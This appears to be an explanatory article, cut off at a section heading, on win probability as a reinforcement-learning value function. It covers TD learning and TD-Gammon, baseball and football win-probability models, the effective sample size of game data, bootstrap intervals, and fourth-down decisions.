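# Win probability and value functions as measures of progress in sport and reinforcement learning

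## What a win probability is and how it relates to a value function

A win probability is the chance that one side will win a game, estimated from the position at a given moment. Sports analysts compute it for a football team on third down or a baseball team in the sixth inning. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take, use a more general quantity called a value function. Both address the same problem, which is that a game's result comes only at the end, and a win doesn't show which earlier plays helped. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, calls this the temporal credit assignment problem, in which the learner has to divide credit and blame among all the moves that led to the final reward.

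A running estimate of the result eases the problem by turning a sparse signal, which arrives only with the result, into a dense one, which gives feedback at every step. If the estimate rises after a play, the play probably helped. How reliable this inference is depends on how the estimate was made and what it is for.

### From rewards to the chance of winning

The *state* is everything that goes into the model about the game at one moment, such as the score, the time left and the position of the ball. A *policy* is the rule, human or machine, by which a player chooses an action in each state. A *reward* is a number that the player receives after an action; in many games it is zero until the very end. The *value function* is the expected total of future rewards from a state $s$, given that the players follow stated policies $\pi$ from there on:

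$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left(r_1+r_2+\dots+r_T \mid s\right)$$

Many systems also discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor below one. Suppose a win earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and nothing is discounted. The total future reward is then 1 if the side wins and 0 if it does not, so its expected value is the probability of winning. Win probability is therefore the value function for this choice of rewards. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, call it a canonical value function of sports analytics.

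Other choices of reward lead to other value functions, which can recommend different play. *Big Ideas in Sports Analytics and Statistical Tools for their Investigation* (Baumer, Matthews and Nguyen, 2023) gives an example from baseball. The score is level in the last half of the ninth inning, the batting side has runners on first and third base with nobody out, and a single run ends the game. George Lindsey, a Canadian defence consultant, tabulated what followed each such situation in games from 1959 and 1960. On his figures, the batting side scores 1.94 runs on average and fails to score 13% of the time. If the pitcher deliberately walks the next batter to fill the bases, the average rises to 2.22 runs, but the chance of not scoring also rises, to 18%, because the fielders can now force out the lead runner at home plate. The fielding side should therefore grant the walk if it wants to maximise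 its chance of winning, but not if it wants to minimise expected runs. The reasoning is sounder than the estimates, because Lindsey had only 119 cases of the first situation and 92 of the second, which makes the difference of five percentage points only about one standard error.

### A best-of-five series of coin tosses

Suppose sides A and B toss a fair coin until one of them has won three times. The score is the whole state, and we can find A's value at each score by working backwards. At 2-2 the next toss decides the series, so the value is 0.5. At 2-1, A wins the series on the next toss half the time, and otherwise the score becomes 2-2, so the value is $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.5=0.75$. At 2-0 the same averaging gives $0.5\times1+0.5\times0.75=0.875$. The value is 0.5 at both 0-0 and 1-1 by symmetry, and at 1-0 it is $0.5\times0.875+0.5\times0.5=0.6875$.

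Suppose A wins the series 3-1 by winning the first two tosses, losing the third and winning the fourth. The table shows the value at each step, first for the fair coin and then for a series in which A wins each toss with probability 0.6.

| Score (A-B) | Value, fair coin | Change | Value, A wins 60% of tosses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-0 | 0.5 | | 0.683 | |
| 1-0 | 0.6875 | +0.1875 | 0.821 | +0.138 |
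| 2-0 | 0.875 | +0.1875 | 0.936 | +0.115 |
| 2-1 | 0.75 | −0.125 | 0.840 | −0.096 |
| 3-1 | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.160 |
| Sum | | +0.5 | | +0.317 |

Each change is the *win probability added* (WPA) of that toss. The changes always sum to the final result minus the opening value, because every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once. *Player Win Averages (1946-2015)* (Palmer, 2016) uses the same accounting for baseball. Each team starts a game with 500 points, where 1,000 points equal a win, and by the end one team has gained 500 and the other has lost 500. Some tosses can change the value more than others, a difference that baseball analysts call leverage. A toss at 0-0 moves the value by 0.1875 either way, and a toss at 2-2 moves it by 0.5.

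Reinforcement learning has its own name for the same subtraction. The *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, is the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state, minus the estimated value of the current one:

$$\delta_t=r_{t+1}+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

Before the winning toss, every reward is 0, so the TD error equals the change in value. On the winning toss the reward is 1, and the value afterwards is 0 because no reward remains, so the TD error is $1+0-0.75=0.25$. Sports tables assign a value of 1 to a game already won and leave out the separate reward, which gives the same result. WPA is therefore the TD error when the only reward is 1 for winning and there is no discounting.

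Player ratings already use both win probabilities and value functions. *Valuing Player Actions in Counter-Strike* (2020) values each action in a team shooting game by how much it changes the team's chance of winning the round. It subtracts the same amount from the player on the receiving end, and adds up each player's values to get their win probability added (WPA). *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Ice Hockey for Context-Aware Player Evaluation* (2018) uses reinforcement learning to estimate an action-value function $Q(s,a)$, the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$, for play in the National Hockey League. The function predicts the next goal rather than the win, so a blocked shot earns credit for making an opponent's goal less likely.

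WPA is harder to interpret when players make decisions. If A leads 2-1 in the fair-coin game and can swap the coin for one toss with a coin that favours A 60% of the time, the value of swapping is $0.6\times1+0.4\times0.5=0.8$. A policy that always keeps the fair coin has a value of 0.75 in that state, so the *advantage* of swapping, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average action there, is +0.05. But A still loses the toss 40% of the time after swapping, and the WPA is then −0.25 even though the choice was correct. A single TD error is mostly luck, but over many repetitions the TD errors that follow an action average out to its advantage.

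### Whose chance of winning?

The right-hand half of the table has the same scores, but every value before the finish is higher. A score of 2-1, for example, is worth 0.75 to one side and 0.84 to another. A win probability always depends on an assumption about who plays the rest of the game, and published figures often assume average players. Baseball-Reference's *Win Expectancy (WE) and Run Expectancy (RE) Stats* defines its figure for an average home team, which wins 40% of the time when it is two runs down in the third inning with runners on first and third and one out. Lindsey, quoted in Albert's *Beyond Runs Expectancy*, had already warned that such calculations describe a "mythical situation in which all players are 'average'".

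Values that assume an average side are useful for rating players, for example in scouting. A side that wins 60% of tosses, scored on the fair-coin values, gains $0.683-0.5=0.183$ per series on average, which measures how much better it is than an evenly matched side. Scored on its own values, the same side gains zero on average, because those values already start at 0.683. A bettor needs the side's own values, since they reflect its actual chance of winning.

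A third possibility is to assume best play. Biro and Walker (2021), in *A Reinforcement Learning Based Approach to Play Calling in Football*, replace the average over a policy's actions with the maximum over all available actions:

$$V^{*}(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^{*}(s')$$

The smallest example has three intermediate states and two possible actions, and the reward is 3 for a win and 0 for a loss. Under best play, the values of the three states are 2.37, 1.94 and 1.68. Dividing by 3 gives win probabilities of 0.79, 0.65 and 0.56 for a player who never picks the worse action. A player who sometimes picks it has a lower chance of winning from the same states.

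### A formula, a backward pass or a fit to past results

For a coin, the value is exact because the set-up specifies the probabilities. In a real sport, people have to estimate them. Brill and colleagues sort the existing methods into simple mathematical formulas, models of the transitions between states, and statistical fits to past games.

The best-known formula comes from Hal Stern, who in 1994 modelled the home team's lead in basketball as a Brownian motion, the continuous random walk that a very long run of tiny coin tosses approaches, with a steady drift added. Let $t$ be the fraction of the game already played, $l$ the current lead, $\mu$ the number of points by which the home team should win over a full game, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the final margin. The rest of the game then adds a normally distributed number of points with mean $(1-t)\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1-t}$,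 so the chance of finishing ahead is

$$p(l,t)=\Phi\left(\frac{l+(1-t)\mu}{\sigma\sqrt{1-t}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The same lead is worth more late in the game because the denominator shrinks.

In *The implied volatility of a sports game*, Polson and Stern (2015) calculate Baltimore's chance of winning the 2013 Super Bowl at half-time, when the four-point underdog led by 15. With $\sigma=10.6$, the expected final margin is $15-4\times0.5=13$ points and the remaining standard deviation is 7.5. The expected margin is therefore 1.73 standard deviations above zero, and Stern's formula gives a win probability of 96%. Bettors on an online exchange priced Baltimore at about 90%, which corresponds to a $\sigma$ of roughly 14 in the formula. Baltimore won by three points, after its price had fallen to just above 30% late in the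 fourth quarter. One game cannot settle which half-time figure was better, but the formula is known to have limits. It ignores who has the ball, and its normal approximation doesn't capture that football points come mostly in threes and sevens, which matters most near the end. The approximation is even worse for hockey or soccer. *Real-time Win Probability and Latent Player Ability via STATS X* (2026) still approximates a team's accumulated match statistics by a Brownian motion in several dimensions, with the caveat that this may not always be appropriate.

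The method of the coin-toss example, called backward induction, also works for games that move in discrete steps. It assigns a value of 1 to a won game and 0 to a lost one, then gives each earlier state the average value of its possible successors, weighted by their probabilities. In the 1970s Palmer wrote a program that did this for baseball, starting with two outs in the last half of the ninth inning and working backwards. If the home team is one run behind at that point with a runner on third, scoring exactly one run ties the game, which Palmer counts as half a win, and scoring more wins it. Lindsey's frequencies for that situation are 20.8% for exactly one run and 5.4% for more, so the value is $0.104+0.054=0.158$. Palmer's program calculated values for 6,480 combinations of inning, score, outs and runners in one short run. Two brothers, Eldon and Harlan Mills, had earlier estimated their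 own tables by simulating thousands of games, but Palmer points out that even a thousand simulations leave a margin of error of three percentage points. Backward induction avoids this simulation error, so any error in its values comes from the transition probabilities.

Lindsey's work is harder to classify under one method. Baumer and colleagues describe the 1961 paper as a calculation from the distribution of runs in each inning. *Bayesian estimation of in-game home team win probability* (2022) instead describes Lindsey as looking up how often home teams had won from a given inning and lead, which is a fit to past results. The 1963 paper, *An Investigation of Strategies in Baseball*, combined the distribution of runs to the end of the half-inning, from each of the 24 arrangements of outs and runners, with the chance of winning from there by score and inning. Lindsey found that the tying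 run and the go-ahead run add most to the chance of winning.

Win probability in American football is hard to calculate by working backward from the end of the game. The game's states combine down, distance, field position, score, clock and timeouts, and the rules that connect them are convoluted. One of the people Brill and colleagues consulted took eight months to build a simulator. Most analysts instead fit a regression or machine-learning model to past plays, each labeled with the game's eventual winner. This approach doesn't require a model of the rules, but it does require a great many games, because all the plays in a game share a single result and so provide much less information than the same number of plays from separate games would.

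### Learning from final results or from later estimates

Fitting a model to past results requires a label for every state, and the obvious label is the eventual winner. In *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, Sutton (1988) argued for using the model's own estimate at the next step instead. These labels are called *bootstrapped targets*, and are unrelated to bootstrap resampling, the statistical technique for measuring uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster says on Monday that the chance of rain on Saturday is 50%, and on Tuesday raises it to 75%. The conventional method waits until Saturday to correct Monday's forecast up or down. Temporal-difference learning raises the forecast for days like Monday as soon as Tuesday's forecast is available.

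Fitting a value estimate to the next estimate can work better than fitting it to the final result, because the next estimate can vary less. At 2-0 in the coin series, the final result is 1 or 0, while the next value is 1 or 0.75. Both average 0.875, but the final result has a standard deviation of 0.33 and the next value 0.125, so averaging the next value gives an accurate estimate after far fewer series. Sutton gives the example of a board game in which a player reaches a position never seen before, moves from it to one known to lose 90% of the time, and happens to win. Fitting the final result rates the new position as winning, whereas fitting the next estimate rates it as bad, which is correct if the known position's record is sound.

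That condition fails if, for example, the known position always leads to a win when it follows the new one, but not in general. The state description then omits something that affects the outcome, and the bootstrapped label for the new position is wrong. Any error in the estimate for the known position also carries over to that label.

Sutton tested the idea on a random walk over five states with an exit at each end, where the true chance of leaving on the right is easy to compute. The procedure, TD(λ), changes the model's weights $w$ at each step in proportion to the latest change in prediction $P$:

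$$\Delta w_t=\alpha\,(P_{t+1}-P_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w P_k$$

$\alpha$ sets the learning rate, the gradient $\nabla_w P_k$ measures how each weight affects an earlier prediction, and λ controls how far back a correction reaches. At λ = 1, the updates over a whole sequence add up to the same change as ordinary fitting to the final outcome, because the total error is the sum of the step-by-step changes. At λ = 0, each update moves only the latest prediction towards its successor. Across 100 training sets of ten walks each, λ = 1 gave the worst estimates. With repeated passes over the same data, λ = 0 was best. With a single pass, the best value was near 0.3, because at λ = 0 information about the result moves back only one state per pass. Fitting to outcomes minimised error on the training walks, as theory requires, but predicted new walks less well. Sutton also proved that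 linear TD(0), trained repeatedly on one set of sequences, converges to the values implied by the most likely transition probabilities given those sequences. In a small game, it therefore gives the same values as backward induction from the observed frequencies, without anyone having to write down the transitions.

The method's early success was TD-Gammon, Tesauro's backgammon program. A neural network estimated the outcome from the board position, the program played whichever legal move led to the highest estimate, and TD(λ) adjusted the network after every move. The program trained only through *self-play*, games against itself. It began with random weights, and its early games could last thousands of moves instead of the usual 50 or 60. After 200,000 games, a network given only the raw position of the checkers played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned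 from expert games. With hand-designed features added, version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against leading human players, and version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Forty games is a small sample in a game of dice, and from version 2.0 the program also searched two moves ahead, so its results were not due to the learned values alone. The method's success was still surprising, because Sutton's proofs covered linear predictions of a fixed process, while TD-Gammon's network was non-linear and its policy changed with every update.

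TD-Gammon's value function accounted for the size of a win as well as its probability. A win before the opponent has taken any checkers off the board is called a gammon and counts double, so the network estimated the chances of an ordinary win and a gammon for each side. A position with a 60% chance of an ordinary win and a 40% chance of an ordinary loss is worth +0.2 points. If half of those losses were gammons instead, the position would be worth 0 points, although the win probability would still be 60%.

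### Checking a forecast that never meets its true value

A game's result shows whether a side won (1) or lost (0), but not how likely it was to win. A single result can't show that a forecast of 0.7 was right, so every check uses many forecasts. The most common check is *calibration*, the agreement between forecasts and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, a side goes on to win from about 70% of the moments at which the model gives it a 70% chance.

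Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In the fair coin series, a forecaster who always gives A a 0.5 chance is perfectly calibrated, because A wins half the time, but still says 0.5 when A leads 2-0. The same is true of any base rate. For example, forecasts that give every home team the league's long-run home winning percentage throughout the game will be calibrated, but they will be of little use by half-time because they ignore the score.

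The *Brier score* penalises this. It is the average squared gap between the forecast probability $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 0 or 1, and lower is better:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A constant forecast of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25. Forecasting the true values after two tosses scores 0.180 on average. The score is 0.25 in the half of series tied at 1-1, where no forecast could do better, and 0.109 in the half where one side leads 2-0. A Brier score therefore means little without a baseline from the same games, since close contests raise every forecaster's score.

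A correct running forecast must also be a *martingale*, a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. If anyone could foresee a rise, the current forecast should already include it. At 1-0 in the fair series, the next value is 0.875 or 0.5, and the average is 0.6875, the same as the current value. Both of the faulty forecasts discussed so far fail this condition. At 2-0, the constant forecaster's next value is 1 if the series ends and 0.5 if it continues, which averages 0.75 rather than the current 0.5. If A really wins 60% of tosses, the fair-coin value at 1-0 rises on average to 0.725 after one toss, an increase of almost four percentage points. In reinforcement learning terms, the TD errors of a correct value function average zero in every state.

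### Forecasting, training and judging play

The right evidence for judging a forecast is its calibration and Brier score on games outside the training data, along with a comparison against simple baselines. The forecast should reflect the actual players, and it can use any feature that predicts wins, even one that doesn't cause them.

Training a policy does not always require well-calibrated estimates. If every estimate in the middle of a game were too high by 0.1, the ranking of moves would not change. In many systems one network, the *critic*, learns the value function, and a second network learns the policy by using the critic's TD errors to adjust which actions it favours. The important evidence is whether the resulting policy wins more, and TD-Gammon's match results are evidence of this kind. The critic's output may not be a chance of winning, because designers often add intermediate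 rewards to make learning easier (reward shaping). Backgammon players may also offer to double the stakes, and TD-Gammon made that decision by feeding the same estimates into a separate formula, where their absolute level matters. Minor doubling errors were among the few faults that Robertie found in its play.

Judging plays requires the most accurate estimates, because each play is judged by the difference between the values just before and after it. Palmer puts the average change in win probability when a starting pitcher faces a batter at about 3.5 percentage points. A model that is two points too high before the play and two points too low after it would still count as an excellent forecaster, but its estimate of the change would be off by four points, which could make an ordinary success look like a failure. Even with correct values, someone still has to choose the baseline player, separate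 the decision from the luck that followed it, and divide the credit among everyone who took part in the play.

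## American football: learning win probability from past games

An American football team has four attempts, or downs, to move the ball ten yards. If it succeeds, it gets four more, and if it fails, the other team takes over where the ball is. A touchdown is worth six points, usually followed by a kick for a seventh, and a field goal, kicked between the posts, is worth three. On fourth down the coach can try for the remaining yards ("going for it"), attempt a field goal, or punt, which gives the ball away but leaves the opponent farther from scoring. Analysts apply win probability most often to this decision, and their estimates must be accurate because the options often differ by only one or two percentage points.

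### From expected points to the chance of winning

*Operations Research on Football* (Carter and Machol, 1971) estimated how many points possession of the ball is worth. A popular account mistakenly credits Virgil Carter, a quarterback for the Cincinnati Bengals, and Robert Machol of Northwestern University with the first win-probability analysis. Their paper did not estimate anyone's chance of winning, and Lindsey's *An Investigation of Strategies in Baseball* had tabulated the chance of winning a baseball game by score and inning eight years earlier. Carter and Machol mention earlier studies of baseball in their first sentence, citing a book review by Lindsey.

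What they did estimate is still a value function, with points as the reward. They coded 8,373 plays from the first 56 games of the 1969 season and used the 2,852 that began a new set of downs. From a spot $x$ yards from the goal line, a team either produces the next score itself, concedes it, or eventually hands the ball over, at which point the opponent has a first down $y$ yards from its own target. The opponent's gain is the team's loss, so

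$$E(x)=7p_{\text{TD}}+3p_{\text{FG}}-2p_{\text{safety}}-7p_{\text{opp. TD}}-\sum_{y}P(y\mid x)\,E(y)$$

A safety is a two-point score for the defence, and each $p$ is the chance of its result from $x$. There were too few plays to estimate 99 such equations, so Carter and Machol divided the field into ten strips and solved one equation for each. Possession was worth 6.0 points in the strip nearest the opponent's goal, 0.2 points about 75 yards from that goal, and −1.2 points in the strip nearest the team's own goal.

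The negative value led Carter and Machol to advise early on that a team close to the goal line on fourth down should run the ball instead of kicking, because a failed run leaves the opponent pinned near its own goal line, which is worth about 1.25 points to the team that ran. If the run scores 30% of the time, it is worth about $0.3\times7+0.7\times1.25=2.98$ points, against $0.98\times3=2.94$ for an easy kick, and the team nearly always has to kick off after the kick, which reduces the kick's value somewhat. But the 30% was a guess, and Carter and Machol also allowed for 20%, which would make the run worth only 2.4 points.

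Expected points do not account for the score or the clock. As the analyst Brian Burke pointed out, a team far ahead in the last quarter will give up points to use up time. The economist David Romer's *It's Fourth Down and What Does the Bellman Equation Say?* applied dynamic programming to games from 1998 to 2000 and found that teams' choices differed greatly from the best ones, but the published version considered only first-quarter decisions, to keep the clock out of the problem. According to Zimmerman's *Estimating the Probability of Winning an NFL Game Using Random Forests* (2023), Burke's own win-probability model sorted past plays into bins by score, time remaining and field position. It then took the share of plays in each bin whose offence went on to win, with some smoothing between similar bins and an adjustment for down and distance.

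### How a modern model is built

Later models replace the hand-made bins with a function fitted to data with one row per play. The inputs usually include the score difference, the time left, the down, the yards needed for a first down, the distance to the end zone and each side's remaining timeouts. Many models add the *point spread*, the margin by which bookmakers expected, before kickoff, that one side would win. Each play's label is 1 if the team with the ball went on to win and 0 if it lost.

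*Using random forests to estimate win probability before each play* (Lock and Nettleton, 2014) fits 500 decision trees to these rows. Each tree splits the plays by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the lead exceeds three points, with only two randomly chosen inputs available at each split. Splitting stops when it would leave a group with fewer than 200 plays. A tree's estimate for a play is the share of wins in the final group that play falls into, and the forest averages the estimates of all 500 trees. One of the inputs is the score difference divided by $\sqrt{1+\text{seconds left}}$, which is close to the ratio in Stern's formula for basketball.

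Yurko, Ventura and Horowitz (2018), in *nflWAR*, use an additive model, which adds up separate curves instead of growing trees. They first estimate the expected points of the current possession and add them to the current lead to get an expected lead $D$. The win probability $p$ then follows from

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=f_1(D)+h\,f_2(t_{\text{half}})+f_3\!\left(\frac{D}{t_{\text{game}}+1}\right)+h\,u\,m_{\text{off}}+h\,u\,m_{\text{def}}$$

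Here $t_{\text{half}}$ and $t_{\text{game}}$ are the seconds left in the half and the game, $h$ is the half, $u$ marks whether the half is in its last two minutes, and $m_{\text{off}}$ and $m_{\text{def}}$ count the two sides' timeouts. The data determine the shapes of the smooth curves $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ and the weights on the timeout terms. The third term lets a lead count for more as time runs out. When Yurko and colleagues left out one season at a time and predicted it from the others, the forecasts were well calibrated in every quarter.

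Most open-source models today use boosted trees, usually built with the program XGBoost. Boosting grows trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors left by the earlier ones. The analyst can also require, for example, that a bigger lead never lowers the win probability. *Analytics, have some humility* (Brill, Yurko and Wyner, 2023) tests models on first-down plays from games they had not seen. It scores them by log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the actual result, so lower is better.

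| Model | Plays used for training | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Brill and colleagues, boosted trees | First downs | 0.440 |
| Lock and Nettleton, random forest | All downs | 0.446 |
| Ben Baldwin's boosted trees | All downs | 0.476 |
| Point spread alone | One line per game | 0.609 |
| Fair coin | None | 0.693 |

The test slightly favours the winner, which was trained on the same kind of play that the test contains. Most of the improvement over a coin toss comes from knowing the state of the game, and the choice of fitting method matters much less. Ruscio and Brady (2021), in *Estimating Win Probability for NFL Games*, compared Lock and Nettleton's forest with a spreadsheet formula from the website Pro Football Reference. The formula is essentially Stern's, with the expected points of the current drive added to the lead and the point spread as its drift. The mean squared errors were 0.15188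 for the forest and 0.15185 for the formula. The formula did slightly better early in games, and the forest did better from soon after half-time. Pelechrinis (2017), in *iWinRNFL*, found that a small neural network (Brier score 0.156) barely improved on logistic regression (0.158).

### How much do 4,101 games contain?

Flexible models may gain so little because they have less data than they seem to. The main dataset in the fourth-down paper has 229,635 first-down plays, but they come from 4,101 games, so about 56 plays share each result. Researchers training networks on the board game Go met the same problem. Since nobody knows the true win probability in real football, Brill and colleagues invented a game in which they could calculate it exactly.

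The field in *random walk football* has yard lines from 0 to $L=4$, and the ball starts at midfield. On every play it moves one yard left or right with equal probability. Team one scores a one-point touchdown if the ball reaches 0, and team two scores one if it reaches $L$. The ball then returns to midfield. The game ends after $T=56$ plays, and a coin toss settles a tie. A touchdown from midfield takes four plays on average.

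Let $W(t,x,s)$ be team one's chance of winning at the start of play $t$, with the ball at $x$ and a lead of $s$. After the last play it is

$$W(T+1,x,s)=\begin{cases}1&s>0\\ \tfrac12&s=0\\ 0&s<0\end{cases}$$

Each earlier value is the average of the two values that can follow it:

$$W(t-1,x,s)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12W(t,\tfrac L2,s+1)+\tfrac12W(t,x+1,s)&x=1\\[2pt] \tfrac12W(t,x-1,s)+\tfrac12W(t,\tfrac L2,s-1)&x=L-1\\[2pt] \tfrac12W(t,x-1,s)+\tfrac12W(t,x+1,s)&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

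If the score is tied before the final play and the ball is on line 1, team one either scores and wins or goes to the coin toss. Its win probability is therefore 0.75, the same as at 2-1 in the coin series. Backward induction gives the remaining values in the table.

Brill and colleagues then estimated the table's values from simulated games alone. They trained boosted trees on time, position and score with the usual win/loss labels, and compared the estimates with the true values, repeating this on 100 training sets. To isolate the effect of plays sharing a label, they kept only $K$ randomly chosen plays from each game and simulated enough games to hold the number of rows at about 229,656. Every row comes from a different game when $K=1$, and the data have the structure of real football records when $K=56$. The estimates became steadily less accurate as $K$ rose, because both their variance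 and their bias increased.

At $K=56$, the 229,656 rows gave the same accuracy as about 128,300 rows that each came from a separate game. The effective sample size is thus 56% of the number of rows, which Brill and colleagues liken to having eight seasons of independent results instead of 16. The loss is large, but far smaller than if each game counted as a single observation. A model trained on one play from each of 4,101 games did much worse than one trained on all of their plays, because the additional plays cover more of the possible states even though they add no new game results.

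The effective share of 56% depends on the number of games, falling to 31% with half as many and rising to 84% with twice as many. Real football has far more states for the same number of games to cover, so Brill and colleagues expect its share to be lower than 56%.

The bias was much worse at the beginning of the game. Large early leads are rare, so the training data contain few examples of them, and many plays come between an early state and the final result used as its label. Win probability is therefore least reliable for judging first-quarter decisions.

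### How wide the intervals have to be

Researchers usually find the margin of error on such an estimate by resampling the data. The *bootstrap* draws a new dataset from the old one with replacement, refits the model, and repeats the process, here 101 times. The middle 90% of the estimates for a given state form a 90% interval. In random walk football, researchers can count how often such intervals contain the true value.

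| What the bootstrap resamples | Intervals containing the true value | Average width, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Individual plays | 60% | 2.7 |
| Whole games | 71% | 3.6 |
| Games, then plays within each game | 76% | 4.2 |
| Games, then plays, with 35% as many games | 90% | 6.3 |

Resampling individual plays treats plays from the same game as if each had its own result, so the intervals come out far too narrow. Resampling whole games helps but isn't enough, because a resample can't include games that might have happened but didn't. Brill and colleagues got the right coverage by drawing fewer games each time, which makes the refitted models vary more. The resulting intervals are 6.3 percentage points wide on average. They still contain the true win probability only about 85% of the time when it is near 30% or 70%, where decisions still matter.

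They found the 35% by checking against the known answer, which is impossible with real games, so they suggest tuning the bootstrap on a highly realistic football simulator instead. The 6.3 points were measured in a toy game, and the same setting may not give 90% coverage in the National Football League (NFL).

### A fourth down against the Colts

In week 10 of the 2023 season, the New England Patriots trailed the Indianapolis Colts by four points with 8:41 left in the third quarter. They had fourth down with three yards to go, 17 yards from the end zone. The fourth-down model of Brill and colleagues values each option by the win probabilities of the situations it could lead to. Every option normally leads to a first down for one team or the other, so their win-probability model needs only first-down plays. Separate models estimate the chances that a conversion or a kick succeeds.

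| Option | Chance of success | Win probability after success | Win probability after failure | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go for it | 48% | 49.9% | 32.5% | 40.8% |
| Field goal | 90% | 40.6% | 32.0% | 39.7% |

The Patriots' overall win probability if they go for it is $0.48\times49.9+0.52\times32.5$, or about 40.9%. The figure for the field goal is calculated the same way and is 1.1 points lower. A punt would have left them at 32.0%. Baldwin, who posts automated fourth-down recommendations online, got a gap of 3.6 points from a different model and labelled the decision "strong".

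Brill and colleagues refitted their whole procedure to 101 resampled datasets, using the bootstrap they had tuned in the simulation. Going for it was better in 56% of the refits and the field goal in 44%. The 90% interval for the gain from going for it ran from −4 to 5 points, so the data do not settle the choice. With the other numbers held fixed, going for it is better only if the chance of converting is above a threshold of just over 41%. A coach who put that chance at 40% instead of 48% would therefore be right to kick. A model of what NFL coaches usually do gives an 85% chance that a coach would choose a field goal in this position.

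It would be a mistake, though, to dismiss every recommendation whose margin is smaller than 6.3 points. That width describes the error in a single win probability, and a coach needs the difference between two. For estimates $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ of the two options' values,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat A-\hat B)=\operatorname{Var}(\hat A)+\operatorname{Var}(\hat B)-2\operatorname{Cov}(\hat A,\hat B)$$

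An error that shifts both estimates equally cancels out of the difference. If the model's estimates for the Patriots are too low, they may be too low by about the same amount after a conversion and after a kick. If each estimate has a normal error and a 90% interval 6.3 points wide, the interval for the difference is 8.9 points wide when the errors are uncorrelated, 6.3 when their correlation is 0.5 and 2.8 when it is 0.9.

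Sharing a model did little to narrow the Patriots' interval, which is nine points wide. The interval was much narrower for a fourth down that the Baltimore Ravens faced against the New York Jets in week 1 of 2022. Punting was better by an estimated 1.3 points, with an interval from 0 to 3, and it came out ahead in most of the refits, so Brill and colleagues recommend it with confidence. Twelve weeks into the same season, the Chicago Bears faced a decision against the Jets in which a field goal had a much larger estimated advantage of 4.2 points, but going for it came out ahead in 40% of the refits. A larger estimated advantage can therefore be less certain than a smaller one.

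Brill and colleagues call a recommendation confident when at least 83% of the refits give the same one. By that standard, recommendations are confident for 48% of all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022 and uncertain for 27%, with the rest in between. About a fifth of the recommendations with an estimated gain below one point still count as confident. They argue that analysts should judge coaches only on the clear cases, and those cases still support the old complaint that coaches are too cautious. Coaches chose correctly on 91% of the plays where they should have kicked, but only 49% of those where they should have gone for it.

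Resampling measures only the error that comes from having a limited number of games. If every refit leaves out the same relevant fact, they can all agree on the wrong answer, so agreement among refits doesn't give the probability that the answer is right.

### Good teams reach good positions more often

Team strength is the most obvious omission from a model that uses only the score. Strong teams take the lead more often, and they also win more often from any given score. The model's estimate of how much a lead helps therefore includes part of the effect of team strength, a problem statisticians call *confounding*.

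Suppose that every game pairs a strong team with a weak one, and that the strong team leads at half-time in 70% of games. It wins 90% of the games in which it leads and 50% of those in which it trails. Across all games, the half-time leader wins $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.5=78\%$ of the time and the trailing side 22%. A model fitted to the score alone learns these figures and is perfectly calibrated. It estimates the difference between leading and trailing as 56 percentage points, but the difference is only 40 points for each team, from 50% to 90% for the strong team and from 10% to 50% for the weak one. The model's forecasts are sound for someone who doesn't know which team is which, but they exaggerate how much taking the lead raises either team's chance of winning.

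Inpredictable's *Expected Points and Relative Team Strength* (2012) found the same pattern in expected points. It grouped plays by the point spread, and at the same field position, stronger teams had clearly higher expected points than weaker ones. The gap widens with distance from the end zone. Even a bad team will probably score from one yard out, but an 80-yard drive takes many plays, and the difference in quality affects each of them.

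Lock and Nettleton account for team strength by including the point spread, so their forecasts do not start at 50%. In Pro Football Reference's formula, results vary around the spread with a standard deviation of about 13.5 points, so a seven-point favourite has about a 70% chance of winning at kickoff. If the score is level at the start of the fourth quarter, the favourite's expected advantage has shrunk to 1.75 points and its chance to about 60%, ignoring possession. Pelechrinis estimated from the data how quickly to discount the teams' ratings, and also found that their influence faded as the score became more informative. Yurko and colleagues deliberately leave out team strength because they want to credit players, and a good team's players would have less to gain if their team started with a high win probability.

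A model used to choose between a coach's options should include the team's actual strength. Brill and colleagues find that the point spread has almost no influence on coaches' fourth-down decisions, although their model implies that it should, for example by making favourites more aggressive late in close games. But the spread only summarises the two teams before the game, so it can't account for everything the coach sees.

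The exact distance is one example, because public records round the yards to go to whole numbers. "Fourth and one" can therefore mean anything from a few inches to a full yard or more. Coaches can see the distance and presumably go for it more often when they need only inches, so the recorded success rate overstates the chance of converting an average fourth-and-one. Every resampled dataset has the same bias. Baumer and colleagues report that the statistician Michael Lopez still found coaches too conservative, but thought that earlier work might have overstated by how much. The choice of play is also missing. The Philadelphia Eagles' "tush push", in which players shove the quarterback forward from behind, succeeds on fourth-and-one far more often than the league's average play.

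Even a model with all these inputs would describe football as teams played it in the seasons that supplied the data. Its values depend on both sides going for it on fourth down about as often as they did then. If coaches follow the advice to go for it more often, drives become less likely to end in a kick, so a first down is worth more and the values behind the advice change. A simulator could account for this by changing how often teams go for it and recalculating, but a model fitted to final results would need data from new games.

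## Cricket and baseball: crediting players with changes in win probability

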